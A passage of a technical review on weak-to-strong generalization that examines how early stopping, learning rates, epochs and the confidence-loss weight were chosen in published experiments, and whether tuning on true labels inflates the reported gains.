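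The decline also depends on what kinds of mistakes the labels contain. To test this, Burns and colleagues started from true labels and flipped some of them so that each set had the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor. In one set they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped those of the longest prompts. They then followed agreement between labels and student during training on three datasets:

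- With labels from a real weak model, students often generalized well at first and then learned the model's errors.
- With errors on the longest prompts, which are easy to learn as a rule, students began copying them much sooner.
- With random errors, generalization often kept improving throughout training, because there was no pattern in the mistakes to learn.

A simpler experiment shows how much the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of SciQ questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The students improved little on their supervisors. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. When they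 added random errors to one such supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues also tried making imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss (reported uncertainty ±0.108). If future students imitate people as readily as Burns and colleagues expect, they may copy their supervisors' mistakes earlier in training than today's students do, and any stopping rule would have less time to help.

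Early stopping may be unnecessary when label errors are random, even if the model memorizes them. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy on cats and dogs after they had fitted every random label. The overall pattern was the same when the random labels were assigned to cats and dogs instead of cars.

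Random label noise is a poor substitute for a weak supervisor when comparing stopping rules. A large network trained on randomly corrupted labels might be almost as accurate at its last checkpoint as at its best one, but the same network could lose a lot of accuracy between those checkpoints if it learns another model's mistakes.

### When theory calls for early stopping

More weak labels can make early stopping more important. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a classification problem in which each example contains signals related to its class, along with noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others hard, as a dog's face might be easier to recognize than its tail. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it guesses at random on examples that contain only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both. It can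 exceed its supervisor by learning the hard signals from examples that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels those examples correctly.

When data are scarce, the student fits its training labels largely by memorizing noise. Oh and colleagues prove that in this regime, a student trained to convergence without early stopping can still outperform its supervisor if the number of examples is above a threshold. They also prove that below a similar threshold, the student keeps a substantial share of the supervisor's errors.

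When data are abundant, the student learns the signals faster than it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that there is an early point at which the student predicts the true class of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and has close to zero error on new ones. In their experiments, accuracy fell with further training, though they haven't proved that it must. They attribute the fall to the mislabelled examples. Once the student fits the correctly labelled examples well, they have little further influence. The mislabelled ones still produce large errors against the weak labels, so they increasingly determine what the student learns, and it starts to forget the hard signals.

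Their simulations used a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy. A student with 75 training examples ended up about as accurate as the supervisor, and one with 2,000 ended up better. With 20,000, the student was nearly perfect early in training and then deteriorated. A test on modified images of handwritten digits gave weaker support. Students trained for a fixed 300 passes had their largest gain over their supervisors, about 2.4 points, with 1,000 examples. With 2,500, they gained only 0.7 points. The standard deviation of the students' accuracies across five runs was 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

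The abundant-data result also suggests a stopping rule that needs very few true labels. A student that answers every training question correctly agrees with the weak labels as often as the supervisor is right, which is 85.1% of the time in the simulation. An overseer could estimate the supervisor's accuracy from a small true-labelled sample and stop training when the student's agreement with the weak labels reaches that level. This rule is an inference from the theorem, and Oh and colleagues don't test it. It would be unreliable for students that never come close to perfect accuracy, because a student can reach the same agreement by copying some of the supervisor's mistakes and making others of its own.

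In another theoretical setting, weak-label stopping fails completely. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the last layer learns. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and the student has infinitely many. The student trains on unlimited examples of the supervisor's predictions, which are numbers instead of classes. The supervisor's prediction function is a sum of components, and after training for time t the student has learned a fraction

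1 − e^(−ψt)

of each component, where ψ is larger for components the student learns quickly. For the targets they study, simple components have a larger ψ than complex ones. The supervisor's errors lie mostly in complex components near the limit of what it can represent, so a student that stops in time can learn the target without most of those errors. For the simplest targets, the best student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's is on the order of 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

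In the same formula, the part of each component that the student has not yet learned is e^(−ψt), which keeps shrinking as training continues. The student therefore keeps getting closer to the supervisor, and its error on held-out weak labels would never start to rise. With weak-label stopping, training would continue until the student was a copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of 0, so the shrinkage would equal the entire gain. Oliveira and Paquette don't calculate this loss, but it follows directly from their formula. Weak-label stopping did better than that in the OpenAI language experiments, perhaps because finite datasets allowed some ordinary overfitting that could be detected with held-out weak labels.

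A penalty on complex solutions can have a similar effect to early stopping. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that in ridge regression, a linear method with such a penalty, a student can outperform a teacher whose penalty was too weak. Tuning the student's penalty raises the same question about which labels to use. In experiments with neural networks, however, Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout, two common ways of restraining a network, and found no significant improvement.

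Even a perfect stopping rule can't correct every error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes brief training on weak labels as a compromise between what the model learned beforehand and what it learns from the labels, with a parameter that sets the weight of each. If both are biased, mixing them generally doesn't produce the correct function, whatever the weight.

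Oliveira and Paquette find a similar limit when the target contains a component that the supervisor cannot represent. In their example, the best stopping time reduces the supervisor's error by no more than a constant factor. When a target has several components, the best time to stop can also differ between them. In another example, by the time the student has learned a small complex component, it is already copying the supervisor's errors on the main one. The best achievable error is then proportional to the supervisor's error raised to the power 5/3 rather than squared. For a supervisor error of 0.001, that is about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, again ignoring constants. These results assume that the network's random features behave like Gaussian variables, which simulations support but the paper doesn't prove.

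In this theory, the best stopping time depends on how complex the target is. An overseer who used true labels to find a good stopping point on an easy task might therefore stop too early on a harder one, before the student had learned the parts that made it hard.

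## Learning rate, epochs and other fixed training settings

Early stopping limits how closely a student fits its supervisor's labels. A lower learning rate, fewer epochs or larger batches can have much the same effect, so choosing these settings without true labels may also reduce PGR. Nobody appears to have measured by how much, and most papers give little detail on how these settings were chosen.

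### How each setting changes the fit

An epoch is one pass over the training data, and the batch size is the number of examples the student processes before each update. With n examples, E epochs and batches of size B, the student makes nE/B updates. If the updates are small and the learning rate η stays constant, the total amount of training is roughly

t = η · nE / B

Doubling the learning rate, doubling the epochs or halving the batch size each doubles t. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, both studied harmless chatbot replies. Both studies trained students on 4,000 weakly labelled examples for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. The 2025 study used batches of 32 and so made 125 updates, while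 the 2026 study used batches of 16 and made 250, so its t was twice as large. The formula is only a rough guide, because many optimizers rescale the updates, small batches make them noisier, and too high a learning rate makes training fail.

In Oliveira and Paquette's theory, a student learns each component of the weak labels at its own speed as t grows. The same idea shows how a learning rate can look best on weak labels without being best. Suppose the labels combine a correct pattern of size 1 with an unrelated error pattern of size 0.5, which the student learns ten times more slowly. Its squared error is e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−t/10))² on true labels and e^(−2t) + 0.25e^(−t/5) on weak labels. With the epochs and batch size fixed, four learning rates give these results, where 1 stands for the best rate (t = 2.7):

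| Relative learning rate | Error on true labels | Error on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.258 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.029 |

The lowest rate is visibly too low with either kind of label, but only the true labels show that the two highest are too high. Tuning on weak labels would choose the worst of the four rates. The numbers are invented and show only the direction of the problem. With limited data, a high learning rate may also make the student memorize individual examples, and held-out weak labels can be used to detect that memorization.

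Adapter rank limits what kind of change the student can make. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. A low rank could keep the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes, but only if those mistakes require more complicated changes than the task itself.

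Burns and colleagues tried LoRA for this reason and found no improvement over ordinary finetuning, their default, even when they varied the rank. They don't give the accuracy at each rank, so it's unclear how much accuracy could be lost by choosing the rank on weak labels. They also point out that their students were poor at copying supervisors, and that restraints of this kind could matter more for models that copy well.

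### When a closer fit makes the student worse

Yao and colleagues' 2025 paper on capabilities and limitations proves a limit on what a closely fitted student can gain. Let D be the student's average divergence from the weak labels, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. With errors measured in the same way,

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

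where C is a positive constant. When D is zero, the student has exactly its supervisor's error. Any setting that pushes D towards zero therefore limits how much better the student can be, but a large D doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the bound also allows the student to be worse. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the same authors prove similar bounds for training losses that measure the divergence in the opposite direction.

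Xu and colleagues identify a case in which disagreement with the supervisor equals the gain. A supervisor trained on different data would make somewhat different predictions, so many possible supervisors could have led to the same student. If the student's predictions equal the average prediction of those supervisors, then for squared error, averaged over supervisors and students,

student's error = supervisor's error − disagreement

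Suppose a student's error equals its supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them. If the supervisor's error is 0.25, a disagreement of 0.10 gives a student error of 0.15, and a disagreement of 0.04 gives 0.21. Choosing the setting with the least disagreement would then mean choosing the smallest gain. However, students trained with different learning rates are unlikely to all meet this condition. An undertrained student also disagrees with its supervisor, because it has learned little.

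The 2025 study also tested training for more epochs. GPT-2-Base (90.95% accuracy after training on true labels) supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Pythia-70M (92.45%) supervised three larger Pythia models. With more epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors, and GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, ended up below GPT-2-Base.

A perfect copy of GPT-2-Base would have scored 90.95%, so GPT-2-XL must also have made mistakes that its supervisor did not. Those mistakes would count as disagreements with held-out weak labels, so weak-label tuning might have prevented part of the decline. Yao and colleagues report accuracy and calibration for different numbers of epochs, but not the held-out agreement needed to tell how many epochs weak-label tuning would have selected.

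They used one epoch in their main experiments "to avoid overfitting", but did not say how they chose that number. Accuracy fell with more epochs, so tuning on true labels would probably have favoured a short run too. A fixed default can therefore give a result close to the true-label optimum, whether or not anyone used true labels to choose it.

### How published experiments chose their settings

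The table covers ten experiments from five studies. "Not stated" means that the paper doesn't say which labels, if any, guided the choice.

| Experiment | Training settings | How the researchers chose them | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | 2 epochs, batches of 32, learning rate not given | Tuned their methods on 8 of 22 datasets with smaller models; early stopping | Weak labels for stopping; repeated checks on true labels during development |
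| Burns and colleagues, chess | 5 epochs, batches of 32, learning rate not given | Fixed, no early stopping | Not stated |
| Burns and colleagues, reward modelling | 1 epoch, batches of 220, learning rate not given | Fixed, no early stopping in the main runs | Not stated |
| Burns and colleagues, linear classifiers on language tasks | 200 epochs, batches of 128, learning rate 0.001 | Fixed, with early stopping | Weak labels for stopping; otherwise not stated |
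| Burns and colleagues, image classification | 20 or 5 epochs depending on the student, batches of 128, learning rate 0.001 | Fixed for each student | Not stated |
| EleutherAI, language tasks | 3 epochs, fixed learning rates | Set in advance, with early stopping | Weak labels for stopping |
| Shi and colleagues, SciQ | Values from OpenAI's published code | Inherited | Depends on how OpenAI chose them |
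| Yao and colleagues, harmless replies | 1 epoch, batches of 32, learning rate 0.00001 | Batch size and learning rate inherited; 1 epoch to avoid overfitting | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues, language tasks | 2 epochs, batches of 32, learning rate 0.00001 or 0.00005 | Fixed, with exceptions for some models and datasets | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues, harmless and helpful replies | 1 epoch, batches of 16, learning rate 0.00001 | Fixed, drawing on earlier work | Not stated |

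Early stopping is the only training setting discussed in connection with weak labels. In their three studies, Burns, Yao, Xu and their colleagues don't say which labels they used to choose the learning rate. Xu and colleagues also mention early stopping, but they don't list a validation set or say what they used to decide when to stop.

Unexplained training settings matter most when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. In the image experiment, AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised two students built on models pretrained on unlabeled images. One student trained for 20 epochs and the other for 5, and Burns and colleagues give no reason for the difference. For the 20-epoch student, the supervisor scored 56.6% and the ceiling 63.7%. If a different number of epochs changed this student's accuracy by half a point, its PGR would change by 7 percentage points.

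Even when training settings are fixed, one method can get more tuning than another. Xu and colleagues compared plain cross-entropy, the usual training loss, with three losses that have extra settings. They report the best result from four, five and six settings respectively for those three losses, but describe no such selection for plain cross-entropy. The results are test accuracies, so the selection probably relied on true labels, though the researchers don't say so.

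On harmless replies, the loss with four settings beats plain cross-entropy by 0.05 to 0.90 points across six pairs of models. With 4,000 test questions and 95% accuracy, the best of four equally good settings would lead by about 0.36 points on average by luck alone, if their errors were independent. Four of the six leads are smaller than that. On a second dataset, which also covers helpful replies, the largest lead is 3.17 points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

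### The tuning protocol in the OpenAI experiments

The original OpenAI study describes its safeguards in more detail than the later papers. Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets (numbered 5 to 12 in their plots). They held out GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets.

If the settings had suited only those eight datasets, or had scored best on them by luck, the methods should have done worse on the other 14. Holding out GPT-4 similarly tests whether settings chosen on small students also work on a large one, although the confidence loss had a higher weight for the largest students.

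The protocol still leaves several things open:

- The held-out datasets resemble the tuned ones. All 22 are public language benchmarks converted to questions with two possible answers, so settings might transfer well among them and badly to a task that people can't check.
- The reported medians cover all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning.
- Chess and reward modelling had no held-out datasets. The paper's headline comparison for reward modelling also uses a student at the level of GPT-3.5, so holding out GPT-4 gave no protection there.
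- The paper doesn't say whether plain finetuning received as much tuning as the new methods.

Some of the selection also happened before any finetuning. Burns and colleagues tried out ideas quickly on linear classifiers, where the confidence loss and bootstrapping both first gave positive results. Bootstrapping trains a series of increasingly large students, each on labels from the one before.

Readers can partly test whether the tuning favoured the eight datasets, because the paper plots accuracy for each dataset separately. For one pair of models, they would read off the accuracy of the supervisor, the ceiling, the plainly finetuned student and the student trained with the confidence loss. The benefit of the confidence loss, in PGR, is then

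(confidence-loss student − plain student) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the average benefit were larger on datasets 5 to 12, which were used for tuning, than on the other 14, that would suggest the tuning favoured those eight. Repeating the comparison with GPT-4 and with a smaller student would show whether the benefit also depends on the model size used for tuning. Burns and colleagues number the datasets in random order, and the eight used for tuning are consecutive. If the researchers chose them by position, the two groups should be similar apart from the tuning.

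With so few datasets, only a large difference would be detectable. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 0.3 across datasets, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.13, so anything below about 0.26 could easily be chance. Comparing the averages wouldn't measure the shrinkage anyway, even if they were equal, because the researchers developed both groups' settings with access to true labels. Measuring it would require a second set of students with settings chosen on weak labels.

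### Inherited defaults

Later papers often copy settings from earlier ones. Yao and colleagues took their learning rate, batch size and maximum text length from a paper by Yang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues cite the same paper for their experiments on chatbot replies and the original OpenAI study for their language tasks. The OpenAI paper doesn't give the learning rate for its main finetuning experiments, so anyone who wants to use the same rate has to look in the code.

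Copying a setting reduces the freedom to search for a flattering result, but the copied value may still depend on true labels for the same task. This may be the case for the settings that Shi and colleagues copied from Burns and colleagues for SciQ. Burns and colleagues tuned on eight datasets but replaced the dataset names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether SciQ was one of them.

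Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate from the default of 0.00001 to 0.00005 for the two smallest GPT-2 models, but only on SciQ and Amazon Polarity, a dataset of product reviews. They don't explain this exception, which may come from a comparison of learning rates on those datasets or from earlier work.

On Amazon Polarity, they attribute the differences between three sizes of GPT-2 student to size. The smallest student's learning rate was five times as high as that of the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

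Using the same learning rate for every student doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the same experiments, a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters had a higher test loss than one with 7 billion. Xu and colleagues suggest that an overly capable student may fit its supervisor too closely. The shared learning rate may instead have suited the smaller student better. Tuning each size separately could settle the question, but they don't report doing so.

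The effect of a learning rate can also depend on the training loss. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with a reversed version that swaps the roles of the student's prediction and the weak label. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the student less as its prediction approaches the label, whereas the reversed loss keeps pushing. They found that the reversed loss moved the student's parameters farther from their starting values in nearly every case. A default learning rate chosen for one loss may therefore train the student too much or too little with another.

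### No comparison across a full grid

No published study appears to train students over a full grid of learning rates, epochs and batch sizes and compare PGR under true-label and weak-label tuning, so the shrinkage for these settings is unknown. The loss OpenAI measured for the stopping point can't be used as an estimate, because the settings interact. Early stopping can partly make up for too high a learning rate, so the losses from tuning each setting separately wouldn't simply add up.

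The missing experiment would take little compute with small models. In the study by Yao and colleagues, an epoch takes only 125 updates. Testing five learning rates and two batch sizes with three random seeds would require 30 training runs, and saving a checkpoint after each epoch would let the same runs test different numbers of epochs. This works only if the learning rate stays constant. Many training schedules lower it gradually, so the first checkpoint of a three-epoch run can differ from the result of a run planned for one epoch.

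## The weight on the confidence loss

The confidence loss mixes the student's own answers into the weak labels, in proportions set by a weight, α. This weight therefore changes the labels the student trains on, unlike the learning rate or batch size, which affect how far the student moves towards the weak labels. Burns and colleagues got their best language results with this loss. They used a higher α for their largest students than for the others but don't explain how they chose it.

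### How the loss works

Take a question with the possible answers "yes" and "no". Let y be the supervisor's probability for "yes" and f the student's. Let h be the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) · CE(y, f) + α · CE(h, f)

where CE is cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the target. The sum equals a single cross-entropy with a blended target:

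target = (1 − α) · y + α · h

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9, which is above the threshold. The pull in the table is the student's probability minus the target, which equals the slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds.

| α | Blended target | Pull towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain finetuning) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
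| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With α at 0.1, the loss still pushes the student to change its answer from "yes", almost as strongly as plain finetuning. With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the target gives "yes" the higher probability, so training on this question only slightly lowers the student's confidence in that answer.

If the threshold is near 0.5, a weak label can flip the student's answer only when the supervisor's confidence in the opposite answer exceeds 0.5/(1 − α). That is 56% for an α of 0.1 and 67% for an α of 0.25. With α at 0.5, even a completely certain supervisor produces only a tie between the two answers. The student may still change its answer, because training on other questions alters the same weights.

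The confidence loss contains no information about whether the student or the supervisor is correct. When they disagree on a question with two answers, exactly one of them is correct, so the student is right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate overall. A high weight α on this loss therefore helps if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor, but otherwise reinforces the student's errors. An overseer with only weak labels can't tell whether the student is more accurate.

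### The threshold and the warm-up

Burns and colleagues set the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as "yes". This suits their language tasks because they had balanced the classes by randomly dropping examples from datasets where one class made up more than 55%. Balancing them requires the true labels. For unbalanced tasks, they recommend estimating the share of each class from the supervisor's predictions, which an overseer could do without true labels.

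If the threshold marks the wrong share of answers "yes", some of the hardened predictions used as targets must be wrong. For example, if only 30% of the answers are really "yes" and the threshold marks 50% "yes", at least 20% of the hardened predictions are wrong. Small batches cause errors even in a balanced task, because a random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 of each answer. A perfect student would still have wrong hardened predictions for about 7% of questions on average, and for about 10% with batches of 16. In the OpenAI experiments, the balancing had little effect for most datasets and pairs of models but improved results significantly in a few cases.

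The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early in training, the student's answers may be little better than guesses, so the gradual increase lets it learn from the weak labels before its own answers have much effect on the loss.

In a run of 500 updates, α would reach its maximum at update 100. With a maximum of 0.75, it would pass 0.5 at about update 67, after which the student's own prediction has more weight than the weak label on any single question. What the student has learned by then depends on the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, so a value of α that works well with one learning rate may work badly with another.

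### The gain and how it depends on student size

The rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% mentioned earlier is for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student. With the confidence loss, the largest students recovered almost the whole gap on many datasets, even with the smallest supervisors. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain finetuning. The loss also had little effect or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

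Setting α to 0 gives plain finetuning, so tuning α on true labels separately for each student size could have avoided most of the small students' drops in performance. These drops suggest that Burns and colleagues used 0.5 as a general setting for the smaller students and did not fit it closely to each one.

It's harder to say how they chose 0.75. By their account, they held GPT-4 out of tuning, yet it is the largest student and the headline result depends on it. At least three explanations are possible:

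- The "largest student models", a plural in the paper, may include some below GPT-4. The researchers could have tuned α on those and applied the same value to GPT-4.
- The best α may have risen with size among the smaller students, and the researchers extrapolated.
- They may have adjusted α after seeing GPT-4's results, which would contradict their account of the held-out model.

Nothing in the paper points to the last explanation or rules it out. The paper doesn't report which students received 0.75, which values the researchers tried, or what PGR the largest student, GPT-4, reaches with 0.5. The result with 0.5 matters because someone who had studied only smaller students would probably have used that value. If GPT-4 does almost as well with it, the headline gain hardly depends on this choice, but if GPT-4 does much worse, part of the gain depends on using 0.75, a value chosen for unknown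 reasons.

### EleutherAI's test with α fixed at 0.5

In 2024, EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It fixed the weight α at 0.5, so this choice, like its stopping rule, didn't rely on true labels for the individual tasks. It trained the student with rank-8 LoRA. Because its hardware processed one example at a time, EleutherAI set the threshold to the median of the 32 most recent predictions.

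The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test, which uses the average difference, gave p = 0.135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI concludes that the loss may have a small positive effect but that the evidence is weak.

If the two losses were equally likely to do better on each dataset, a given loss would come out ahead on 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test are less favourable because they also depend on the size of each difference, so the differences on the other five datasets must have been relatively large. A fixed α of 0.5 seems to have helped slightly on most tasks and hurt more on a few. An overseer would have no obvious way to tell from weak labels which tasks those were.

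The contrast with OpenAI's result is not evidence that fixing α shrinks the gains, because OpenAI also used 0.5 for all but its largest students, and both groups used weak labels to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI also notes that the original experiments found little effect for models of this size. To place its models on OpenAI's plot, it assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B corresponds to a model with about one 60,000th of GPT-4's compute, and the student has 256 times as much compute as its supervisor. OpenAI's models span a roughly ten-million-fold range in compute.

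The test therefore gives little evidence about how much of the large gain for GPT-4 would remain with a fixed α. It does show that the gain is hard to find with a much smaller student. The two studies also differed in model family, training method and accuracy measure, so even a clear difference in results would not have isolated the effect of tuning.

### Values chosen in later papers

Later researchers have mostly used a smaller α. In their work on reversed losses, Yao and colleagues set it to 0.2. They trained GPT-2 students with small batches of 16 and wanted the main loss to dominate, so that random variation within a batch would do less harm. Hardened predictions are wrong more often in small batches, which supports their reasoning. They describe no search over other values, so 0.2 is a fixed default. At this setting, the confidence loss slightly improved accuracy on harmless chatbot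 replies.

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied whether a student can acquire fairness, privacy and robustness from its supervisor. In their main experiments, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. They plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy on altered inputs and chose the α with the best combination of the two. The best value was 0.1 for inputs altered to mislead the model and 0.25 for sentences rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English. They chose the warm-up and the number of epochs the same way.

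Plotting accuracy requires true labels. For the misleading inputs, they split the data into 40% for training the supervisor, 40% for weak labels and 20% for testing, and list no validation set. They say they chose the weight of their robustness training on the test subset, and they describe the choice of α as a continuation of the same analysis, so they almost certainly chose α on the test labels too. They don't say which split they used for the rewritten sentences.

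They also varied the maximum α from 0 to 1 and found that performance tended to get worse as it rose. This is the most direct published sign that α matters, although it concerns robustness and fairness as well as ordinary accuracy, and mostly small students. It agrees with OpenAI's finding that an α of 0.5 slightly harms small students. These students may not have needed the confidence loss at all, since plain finetuning (α = 0) would be the best choice if performance declined steadily from 0. In the test with misleading inputs, however, an α of 0.1 gave the highest accuracy.

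Xu and colleagues tried six settings for the confidence loss, combining two maximum weights (0.5 and 0.75) with three warm-up lengths (20%, 50% and 100% of training). Their weight applies to the weak label, so it corresponds to 1 − α, and they write that it rises from 0 to the maximum. Taken literally, this means the student would start by training only on its own answers, and α would fall from 1 to 0.5 or 0.25, the reverse of OpenAI's schedule. This may be a slip in the notation.

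| Study | Student | Maximum α | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Largest students | 0.75 | Not stated |
| Burns and colleagues | Other students | 0.5 | Tuning on smaller models and eight datasets; details not stated |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | Fixed |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 models | 0.2 | Argument from batch size |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, misleading inputs | Pythia 410M | 0.1 | True labels, apparently the test set |
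| Pawelczyk and colleagues, rewritten sentences | Pythia 410M | 0.25 | Accuracy curves, split not stated |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen and image models | 0.5 or 0.25 if read literally | Best of six combinations |

The values range from 0.1 to 0.75. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.1 still trained the student to answer "no", while a weight of 0.75 trained it to stay with "yes". A researcher who takes a default from the literature could therefore train the student quite differently depending on which paper it came from.

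### Losses with other weights and cut-offs

The confidence loss is one of several that try to keep a student from fitting the weak labels too faithfully. Another is reverse cross-entropy:

reverse CE = −f · log y − (1 − f) · log(1 − y)

For a weak label of 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probability, f, is also 0.6. The reversed loss has no weight to choose, and for the same label it is linear in f and lowest at f = 1. It makes the student confident in whichever answer the supervisor rates more likely, whereas the confidence loss makes the student confident in its own answer.

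The reversed loss performs best when the supervisor is right but unsure. Xu and colleagues moved the weak labels to within 0.0005 of one half without changing which answer had the higher probability. Students trained with the reversed loss stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy did much worse.

Two losses that combine the ordinary and reversed forms reintroduce a hyperparameter. Symmetric cross-entropy adds the two forms with a weight on each, and Xu and colleagues tried five pairs of weights. Their own confidence-adaptive loss uses the reversed form for the least confident weak labels and the ordinary form for the rest. They set the confidence cut-off so that 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of examples fall below it. Given that share, the cut-off can be computed from the weak labels alone, but the share itself still has to be chosen.

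The next table shows for how many pairs of models each loss gave higher test accuracy than plain cross-entropy. HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and ImageNet is an image classification benchmark.

| Loss | Settings tried | Harmless replies (6 pairs) | HH-RLHF (6) | Amazon Polarity (3) | ImageNet (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
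| Confidence loss | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Confidence-adaptive loss | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

On harmless replies, even the best of six versions of the confidence loss scored below plain cross-entropy for five of the six pairs. No other way of choosing among the six versions could have scored higher on the same test, so tuning on true labels can't have inflated a gain there. On HH-RLHF, the confidence loss scored higher for every pair, but four of its six leads were below 0.4 points. With 4,000 test questions and accuracy near 67.5%, picking the best of six equally good versions would add about 0.9 points by luck if their errors were independent. The other two leads, of 1.3 and 1.7 points, are harder to explain by luck.

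A loss without a weight isn't necessarily safe. Reverse cross-entropy beat plain cross-entropy on all six HH-RLHF pairs without any selection among settings, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 44.7% for one student and from 66.7% to 54.6% for the other. An overseer who adopted it after good results on chatbot replies would have done badly on images and might not have noticed. The advantage also varies between language models. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the ordinary form in 10 of 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models, but with Pythia models reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12.

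Xu and colleagues argue that the confidence loss needs careful tuning of its warm-up and that the two combined losses are more robust and easier to tune. Their tables don't test this claim, because they contain only the best result for each loss. To support it, Xu and colleagues would have to publish the result for every setting. A loss whose worst setting is nearly as good as its best would suit an overseer without true labels, even if another loss had a higher best result.

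EleutherAI tried two other variants, which gave weaker results, and neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. The first replaced the student's hardened prediction with its actual probability, which turns the extra term into a penalty on uncertainty. When the student's probability is 0.6, this penalty pushes it towards "yes" with a strength of only about 0.10α, compared with 0.40α under the original loss, so it has little effect on undecided cases. The second skipped examples on which the student was already confident. Its cut-off was the median confidence of the weak labels, which can be computed without true labels.

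Burns and colleagues mention, only in an appendix, a variant that needs neither α nor a threshold computed across a batch. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9, the target for "yes" is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, so the target favors the more confident model's answer. In preliminary experiments, this variant consistently beat plain finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate random label noise, brought no improvement.

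### Choosing α without true labels

Weak-label tuning would be a bad way to choose α. The confidence loss lowers agreement with the supervisor, so a researcher who picked the α with the highest agreement on held-out weak labels would tend to pick the lowest value tested. If that value were 0, the researcher would usually end up with plain finetuning.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the PGR would then fall from nearly 80% to about 25%. This loss of up to 55 points would be far larger than the 10 points lost by choosing the stopping point on weak labels. The estimate is an inference from the agreement results, and nobody has run the selection. For small students, the same rule would do no harm and might help slightly, because plain finetuning worked better for them.

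A fixed default avoids this failure, and there is some evidence that it can work for language tasks. Burns and colleagues used the same α for a given student across all 22 datasets, including the 14 they had not used for tuning, and most datasets improved. The loss also makes the stopping point matter less, so an overseer would mainly have to choose one α for a whole group of tasks, rather than decide when to stop each run. This would reduce the need for true labels, provided the same α works on new tasks.

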